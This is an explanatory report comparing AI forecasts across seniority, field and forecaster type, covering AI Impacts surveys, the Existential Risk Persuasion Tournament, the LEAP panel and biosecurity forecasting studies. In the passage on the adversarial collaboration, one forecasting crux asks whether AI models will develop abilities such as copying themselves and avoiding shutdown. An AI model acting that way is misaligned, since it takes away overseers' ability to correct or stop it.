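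All these surveys reach mostly young researchers. The average respondent in 2016 had been in the field for under nine years, and the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five. Senior people also answer less often, as Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Finding no trend with seniority in such a sample is therefore good evidence about researchers aged 30 or 40 but little evidence about those aged 65.

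### Are senior researchers calmer about risk?

Seniority could affect how alarmed researchers are about HLMI without affecting when they expect it. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run outcome, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table below gives the share of each group that put at least 5% on that outcome.

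| Group | Put at least 5% on "extremely bad" |
|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

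AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect. The citation figures fit this conclusion, since even the most cited researchers are within two points of the average. The figures for time in the field fit it less well, because the share falls at every step and ends ten points below the average. The experience groups also overlap, which hides part of the difference, since everyone with twenty years in the field is also counted among those with five. About half of the respondents had five years or less, so the share among them must have been a little over 60%.

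The ten-point difference may not mean much. If the group with twenty years in the field had only about a hundred members, a difference that size could be chance. The 5% threshold is also a problem because 5% was the median answer. It separates someone who answers 3% from someone who answers 5%, though they may hold nearly the same view.

If the decline is real, it seems to follow time spent in AI more closely than age. People who started a PhD twenty or more years earlier gave 54.7%, nearly seven points more than people with twenty or more years in their current field. Some of the first group must have come to AI later from other subjects. People who have worked in AI for a long time might be calmer because they have seen earlier alarms prove false, or because calmer people stay in the field. The survey can't separate these explanations, and neither would show that the veterans' probabilities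 are too low.

The region where respondents trained also matters, but not on every question. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked directly about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the median was 10% among respondents trained in Asia and 5% among those trained in Europe or North America. On the question about five kinds of outcome, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region.

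### Do people forecast AI within their own lifetime?

The best-known test of this suspicion uses public predictions instead of surveys. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. For 55 of them, they could estimate the forecaster's year of death and compare it with the predicted year. If the strict version of the suspicion were right, most of the predicted years should be close to the forecaster's expected year of death. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of it in either direction.

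If the differences were spread evenly over the sixty years centred on the forecaster's death, about 17% of them, or nine of the 55 predictions, would fall in that ten-year window by chance, three fewer than actually did. A simpler count from the same database kept one prediction per person and assumed that everyone lives to 80. In that count, only 19 of 46 people predicted human-level AI within their own lifetime.

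Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a different habit, predicting AI in 15 to 25 years whatever the forecaster's age. A date that near makes the work seem relevant, but is too far off for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong within their current career. Of the 95 predictions, 34 were for 16 to 25 years ahead. They also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, but Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had mistaken a spreadsheet column recording how each prediction was reached for one recording who made it. The mistake undermines the comparison with non-experts but not the lifetime test, which depends on ages.

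If forecasters of all ages habitually said "about twenty years", that would explain why age and predicted wait hardly correlate in this database. Correcting for seniority wouldn't remove this bias, because junior and senior forecasters would share it. Survey respondents don't seem to have the habit, since their predicted wait for HLMI nearly halved between 2016 and 2023.

Human-level AI may be the wrong event for testing whether hopes of escaping death bias forecasts. AI Impacts points out that uploading a mind or reaching the singularity might save a forecaster's life fairly directly, while human-level AI would not obviously do so. It also suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. The combined regression by Zhang and colleagues tests this while holding career length fixed, so an opposite effect of age could not mask a wish for early arrival.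 Respondents who were more hopeful about AI's effect on society expected a wait about 3% shorter, a difference far from statistically significant. This is the closest the surveys come to measuring wishful thinking, though it covers respondents' hopes for humanity rather than for themselves.

### From gaps to errors

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published a breakdown by career stage. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) groups its 111 respondents by type of job. The monthly panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is also divided by profession, into AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters.

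A newer breakdown would not settle the funder's problem, because HLMI has not arrived and nobody can score a probability of extinction. All the results on seniority and region, even the 44-year gap between Asia-trained and North American respondents in 2016, therefore measure differences between groups' forecasts, not forecast errors. Sarma and colleagues also point out that experts have no track record on AGI, which makes their calibration hard to judge.

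The milestones avoid this problem because many of them now have known dates. Zhang and colleagues planned to score researchers' forecasts as more milestones resolved. The Putnam mathematics contest would be a good first test because the field's error there was large, but only 45 people forecast that milestone in 2016. If their answers varied as much as the HLMI dates did, a difference would have to be at least about 45% per standard deviation of seniority to be distinguished from chance. The 2023 survey has around 250 forecasts for each task, enough to detect a difference of under 20%, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues have published the anonymised answers.

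## Compare superforecasters with domain experts

Nobody has scored AI forecasts by career stage, but the Forecasting Research Institute has scored them by type of forecaster. The institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could change each other's minds, and whether people who forecast the next few years well hold particular views about the rest of the century.

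### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, but the institute's posts differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's own table of forecasts about AI risk includes 88 superforecasters.

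The institute recruited the superforecasters with Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. It found the experts by advertising and by approaching academic departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. About 30 counted as experts on AI and 14 as experts on biological risk. Eight of the 14 were graduate students, and Williams warns against treating the 14 as representative of their field.

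*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes four stages of forecasting. Participants first made individual forecasts, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Each superforecaster team then merged with an expert team and debated the questions again. Finally, participants submitted individual forecasts again.

The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that helped other people forecast better. Some forecasts ran to 2100, too late to award prizes based on the outcome, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for years after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who came closest scored highest.

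### AI went faster than forecast, climate technology slower

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results. MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

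| What happened by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances of at least that much progress, an unbiased group would average about 50% over many such questions. The experts averaged about 25 points below that, and the superforecasters about 40 points below. The experts did better, but the 25-point error both groups shared was larger than the 15-point gap between them. The four results, like the survey milestones, are far from independent.

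A separate set of forecasts shows the same ordering. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected predictions of benchmark scores, including some from superforecasters at the company Hypermind. Sarma and colleagues report that these superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and Metaculus users were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

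Superforecasters may have known less than experts about where AI stood in 2022. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the two groups' figures for current spending on AI training. Superforecasters put it at $35 million, while experts put it at $60 million, which is also the figure in a model by Epoch AI. A short briefing might have removed this disagreement, since it was about the present.

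On climate technology, the experts' forecasts were further from the truth.

| In 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

On both questions, both groups predicted faster progress than occurred. The experts expected nearly twice as much carbon capture as the superforecasters did, but this difference was again far smaller than the error the groups shared, since even the superforecasters' figure was 32 times too high.

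### Do experts overrate their own technology?

The two sets of results suggest that experts tend to expect their own technology to advance quickly. This tendency would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where progress was faster than almost anyone expected, and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Better information can't explain both results, because it should have made climate technology experts more accurate in their own field too.

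If the explanation is right, the lean should disappear when experts forecast outside their own field. Hadshar's figures allow a rough check for AI. Forecasters predicted when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. The median date was 2046 both for the nine AI experts and for the full group of about two dozen experts, most of whom worked on other topics. The superforecasters' median was 2060. Later surveys reversed the order of the two groups. In a survey after the tournament, the median probability of AGI by 2070 was 20% among 23 AI experts, 25% among all 59 experts, and 13% among 78 superforecasters.

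Experts from other fields expected about as much from AI as the AI experts did, which counts against the idea that experts favour their own subject. The comparison is imperfect because the full group included general researchers on existential risk, many of whom probably follow AI closely. Knowing whether the AI experts also expected cheap hydrogen would help test the idea.

The results better fit a broader pattern, in which the experts in this tournament tended to expect more change than the superforecasters did, whether the change was a higher test score, a cheaper fuel or a catastrophe. Hadshar notes that superforecasters gave lower estimates on most questions, with the widest disagreement on AI. One exception is the risk that a natural pathogen kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams reports that superforecasters put this risk at 1% and biological-risk experts put it at 0.85%.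 Natural plagues are an old danger, so a group that expects more from new technology has no reason to consider them more likely. But only seven of those experts completed the final survey, and a gap this small could easily be chance.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, but the direction of error differed between the two subjects. Moving every superforecaster's estimate towards the experts' would have improved the AI forecasts and worsened the climate ones.

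### Nearly equal accuracy overall

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field had almost identical scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

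Individual superforecasters and domain experts failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done worse than either group on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose by more than both groups had expected.

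Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, a gain more than five times the largest gap between groups. But there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on the AI questions, though there were only a handful of these and they were closely related. The two groups' near-equal accuracy over 38 questions is therefore not a reason to trust them equally on AI.

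### The dispute over extinction

The groups differed much more on risk. The table gives each group's median probability that AI causes human extinction (or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive) and that it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
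| Experts' figure as a multiple | 200 | 37 | 8 |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts' figure as a multiple | 35 | 7 | 6 |

The ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts shrinks as the horizon lengthens, so part of their disagreement is about how soon a disaster could happen. They also disagree about risks other than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median forecasts for extinction from all causes by 2100 of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The two groups were closest on nuclear war.

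Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the tournament's journal paper, report that superforecasters and domain experts did little to change each other's views in four months of discussion. They also found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They think people may look for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of being embarrassed by a wrong answer. That is possible, but someone who sincerely thinks AI will be harmless until it becomes very capable would make the same forecasts.

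The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

People with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting others' answers, tended to give lower probabilities of extinction. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for the five AI experts. This result is weak evidence. Hadshar explains that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them know, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. It is also unknown whether skill at predicting other people's answers carries over to predicting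 events in 2100.

### Why accuracy so far cannot settle it

Even knowing that humanity had survived to 2100 would barely help show which group's forecast was better. Suppose a funder starts out thinking that the two groups are equally likely to have the right probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%. If humanity survives, the funder's confidence in the superforecasters should rise from 50% to 50.7%. Survival to 2030 would raise it only to 50.005%. Extinction would strongly favour the experts, but nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts.

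The remaining arguments are indirect. The most natural one is that superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, so they probably expect powerful AI too late, and so their probability of extinction is too low. The first two steps are plausible. The strength of the third depends on how much their risk estimates would rise if they expected powerful AI sooner, which the survey after the tournament asked about.

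In the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered the survey gave a median probability of 0.225% to extinction from AI by 2100. When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they gave 1%, so timing does matter to them. The AI experts went from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. The experts' figure was still six times as high as the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before, so correcting the superforecasters' error about the pace of AI would leave most of the disagreement in place. The survey question left "extinction" undefined, so the before and after figures are not perfectly comparable.

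### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI to find out what else they disagreed about. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the staff of its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism movement.

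The median sceptic initially gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, while the median concerned participant gave 25%. After eight weeks the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk had started to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out, so the five-point fall was not clearly due to persuasion.

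These figures don't represent the typical gap between superforecasters and experts, because the institute chose people who disagreed. Their final medians differ by a factor of more than 160, compared with eight in the tournament. The collaboration is more useful for ruling out explanations of the disagreement. Lack of effort doesn't explain it, since the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Nor does unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments, since each side could summarise them well.

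Both groups expected powerful AI, so disagreement about whether it is coming doesn't explain the gap either. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about the consequences. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

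The two sides came close to agreeing when the forecast covered a thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, such as a collapse in population or very low well-being. The concerned group put the risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Some sceptics described a 1% risk of extinction as high. Their low figures for 2100 therefore don't mean they thought AI was safe.

Participants also searched for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would become less worried if it was no. The institute calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between the median pair from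 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI capability were weaker cruxes. Another informative question was whether the participants' peers would change their minds.

The remaining disagreement came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The tournament's results give the sceptics some support, because the no-change rule did well across the full set of questions. But expecting slow change worked worst on AI benchmarks, and a funder has to decide which kind of question extinction from AI resembles, which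 no score from 2025 can settle.

More tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he does, it would be a second and larger failure by the superforecasters on the pace of AI. Given how the sceptics answered, it would be much weaker evidence about the danger of AI than about its pace.

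### Biosecurity forecasts and what testing showed

In a third study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how the risk would change if language models reached certain levels of capability. One level, matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, could be tested immediately. The test measures the ability to give practical help with laboratory problems.

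The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year and the risk at that level at 1.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports similar results for superforecasters. When the institute announced the study, it put the increase at two to five times across the two groups. The experts' medians imply a fivefold increase, the top of that range, so the superforecasters may have expected a smaller rise.

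The two groups also agreed about timing, and both expected progress to be slower than it was. TIME reports that they answered between December 2024 and February 2025. Most expected models to reach the virologists' level after 2030. In April 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that had been running the test on AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test, even on problems from their own specialities. The typical forecast was at least five years too late, even among those who knew virology.

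In the tournament, biological-risk experts gave a 1.01% chance of extinction from pathogens by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.012%. But the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for specific events such as laboratory leaks and the use of bioweapons. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also reports similar medians from six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed one estimate of deaths from bioterrorism. On biology, the groups seem to disagree when the question is about the distant future and covers every possible route to disaster.

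Forecasters erred in the opposite direction about how much AI could help beginners in a real laboratory. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of novices who would complete all three tasks.

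| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the superforecasters and the virologists. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but the order stayed the same in more than three quarters of the samples when Parry and colleagues resampled the data. The virologists greatly overestimated novices who had no AI, so enthusiasm for AI can't be the whole reason for their error. They may have forgotten how hard their own work is for a beginner.

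Within one year, forecasters underestimated AI's progress on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work. An expert who underestimates AI on the first question can overestimate it on the second. Superforecasters tended to expect less of AI, which brought them closest to the result in the laboratory trial.

Respondents' risk estimates again had little to do with their accuracy. The median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% among all 77 respondents and 0.18% among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, and opinions varied widely in both groups. The median expert in the earlier study had said that the annual risk would rise to 1.5% if models passed the virology threshold, but the later estimate was only 0.3% even though models had already passed it. The later survey used different people and a slightly broader definition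 of an outbreak, and some respondents may have been counting on safeguards, with which the earlier experts put the risk at 0.4%. Still, a funder should be wary of assuming that people will revise their forecasts as far as they once said they would.

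## Compare fields of expertise

A funder's domain experts might include a computer scientist, an economist and an engineer at an AI company. People often assume that economists are sceptical about AI and company staff are optimistic. If that is true, and one of the two groups forecasts more accurately, the funder has a reason to adjust forecasts by field.

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of them: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

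Unlike the surveys of AI researchers, LEAP has written rules for deciding the answer to each question, pays prizes for accuracy, and plans to ask the same people the same questions again. Repeating the questions would let the institute distinguish a change of mind from a change in who answered.

### Small differences between fields

Murphy and colleagues looked at 14 questions on which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Most covered several dates, and many asked for low, middle and high estimates, which made 68 forecasts in all. Four fields form six pairs, so comparing each pair on every forecast took 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level.

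Chance alone would produce about 20. An excess of 12 would be surprising if the comparisons were independent, but they overlap heavily. If the economists happened to include a few people who doubted self-driving cars, their doubts would affect 18 of the 408 comparisons. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the fields largely predict similar futures, and that the results cast doubt on the stereotypes about economists and company employees. (The heads of AI companies do expect much faster progress than the median expert.)

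Comparisons of small groups can miss real differences, though. Murphy and colleagues measure the gap between two groups as the chance that a random member of the first forecasts more progress than a random member of the second, minus the chance of the reverse. Between experts and the public the gap averaged 0.16, so a random expert would forecast more progress than a random member of the public about 58% of the time. If two fields truly differed by 0.16, a comparison of 60 people from each would find a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time.

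A single insignificant comparison therefore proves little, but 408 comparisons together are more informative. If every pair of fields differed by 0.16, well over a hundred comparisons should have been significant. A typical gap of 0.05, which is close to a coin toss, would produce roughly the 32 that were. The test is weakest for the leading laboratories, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

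The public differed more clearly from the experts. It expected less progress than they did in 71% of the 68 forecasts and more in 21%. For example, the median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%. But the public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up a larger share of new-drug sales in 2027 than the experts did. It also gave slightly more weight to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, though *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the question's wording makes the answers hard to interpret.

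Superforecasters and experts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of the forecasts. Where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less, as they had in the 2022 tournament. The largest differences went in both directions:

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| AI-discovered share of new-drug sales, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |

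Superforecasters expected less of self-driving cars than even the public did, but far more of AI-discovered drugs than any other group. A funder who assumed they were generally cautious about AI would wrongly expect their drug forecasts to be low.

### What the spread leaves for field to explain

Experts in the same field still disagree a great deal, and each expert is also unsure of the answer. Murphy and colleagues separate these two sources of variation with a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance:

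total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 20% of work hours and another expects 40%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The two central forecasts each lie 10 points from their average, which adds 100. The total variance is 200, half from each expert's own uncertainty and half from the disagreement between them.

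The real panel's results were close to this example. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement among them. For work hours in 2030, 53% came from individual uncertainty and 47% from disagreement. A typical expert's median on that question was 18% of work hours, but the middle half of the combined distribution ran from about 7% to about 35%.

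A forecaster's field could explain only part of the 51%, and none of the uncertainty that each person has about their own answer. With 60 people in each of two fields, the smallest significant gap between them would be about 0.2 on the scale above. If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of that size would account for roughly 3% of the disagreement between people and 1.5% of the total variation. A gap of 0.05 would account for about 0.2% of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues don't yet know what accounts for the rest.

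### The Millennium Prize question

Mathematics offers an early chance to look at errors as well as gaps between groups. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems, six of which were then unsolved. *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's probabilities, and the other columns of the table show how each probability would score.

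| By the end of | Median expert | Error if yes | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | −0.90 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 20% | −0.80 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2040 | 60% | −0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

AI solved one of the problems within a year of the survey. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the work took 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and a computer checked it in the language Lean. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent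 checks* (2026), two organisations behind Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

The probabilities for 2027 and 2030 were much too low as forecasts of what AI could do, but it is less clear how the question should resolve. Its rules require credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and would probably have been impossible without it. If there are no credible reports, the question resolves to no.

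The Clay Mathematics Institute has worded its statements carefully. In September, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the Navier-Stokes problem as having "apparently been settled". On 4 December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of enormous historic significance, but added that reaching the required human understanding would be arduous. A lenient judge could treat these statements as reports that solutions exist, while a strict one could say that the institute has so far reported only announcements.

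Many forecasters seem to have assumed that someone had to win the million dollars, though the rules don't require it. People with low forecasts often considered a yes by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible however good AI became, because the Clay Institute must wait at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and the only prize so far took more than seven. If the judges did require a prize, none could come before late 2028, and the 10% forecast for 2027 would get a nearly perfect score of 0.01, rather than the terrible 0.81 it gets without that requirement.

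A funder who wants to learn about the pace of AI should score the forecasts on the mathematics and ignore the prize. This gives an error of −0.90 for 2027, but part of that error reflects respondents' views of the Clay Institute's procedures rather than AI. The three rows count as one piece of evidence because a single proof decides them all.

Correcting for field would have made almost no difference in the Forecasting Research Institute data, where the four fields, the superforecasters and the public all gave largely similar answers. Individuals differed far more. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less. If the question resolves yes, the first group's errors will be at most 50 percentage points and the second group's at least 90.

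The written reasons offer some clues about who was closer, but they would be hard to use in advance. Optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. A rival company did it after 20 months. One sceptic cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems, so knowing them well evidently didn't guarantee a good forecast. Mathematics is not one of the panel's four fields, so LEAP doesn't test whether mathematicians as a group did better or worse.

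The panel's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, asked for forecasts of the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, though the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.

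### Superforecasters overtake the experts

At the end of 2025, superforecasters still expected slower AI progress than experts on most questions where the groups differed. By the eighth LEAP survey, in April and May 2026, the order had reversed on some questions, with superforecasters expecting faster progress than experts.

| Forecast in spring 2026 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
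| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Average expected impact of AI by 2040, on a scale up to 10 | 7.89 | 8.06 | 7.25 |

The first two rows use METR's time horizon, which is the longest software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The third uses a scale on which 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier median date for AGI, 2047 against 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

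Superforecasters still averaged lower than experts on the impact scale, but the gap had halved in nine months. At the start of that period, superforecasters averaged 7.50 and experts 7.86. Superforecasters then raised their estimates by about twice as much as experts did. These averages cover only people who answered both times, so the change can't come from new members joining. Superforecasters may have revised more because people with a record of accurate forecasting respond more quickly when events prove them wrong, or simply because they started lower and had more room to move.

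Calling superforecasters the new enthusiasts would be an exaggeration. After the fifth survey, in February 2026, the institute published a summary of when superforecasters expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment, the forecasting company, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for their answers and that the full report was more nuanced.

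However, a funder who had learned from the 2022 tournament to move superforecasters' dates towards the experts' would have changed the date for eight-hour tasks from 2028 to 2030. The evidence so far suggests that this is the wrong direction. On 8 May 2026, before the survey had closed, METR estimated the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was double the best figure when the survey opened less than three weeks earlier, and already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

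The horizon would have to grow 2.6-fold from there to reach eight hours. Murphy and colleagues thought in 2025 that it was probably growing by a factor of four to ten each year, but they were very uncertain. If it quadrupled each year, it would reach eight hours around January 2027. Even if it only doubled each year, it would get there in autumn 2027. Both groups' dates therefore look too late, the experts' by more.

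METR (2026) noted in January that its updated set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. A long horizon is difficult to measure accurately without harder tasks, so the date when METR officially confirms one could depend on when it adds them.

Superforecasters and experts also changed order on one question about harm. In the ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives medians of 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. In 2022 superforecasters had given much lower probabilities of catastrophe than experts, but catastrophe there meant the death of a tenth of humanity. Someone can think without contradiction that a serious accident is likely and that a disaster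 on that scale is not. The change in order is therefore weaker evidence of a change of mind than the revised impact scores.

As in the survey after the 2022 tournament, forecasts of the bigger disaster depended heavily on the assumed pace of AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow up to 2030, and 10% if it was rapid.

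### Growth and jobs

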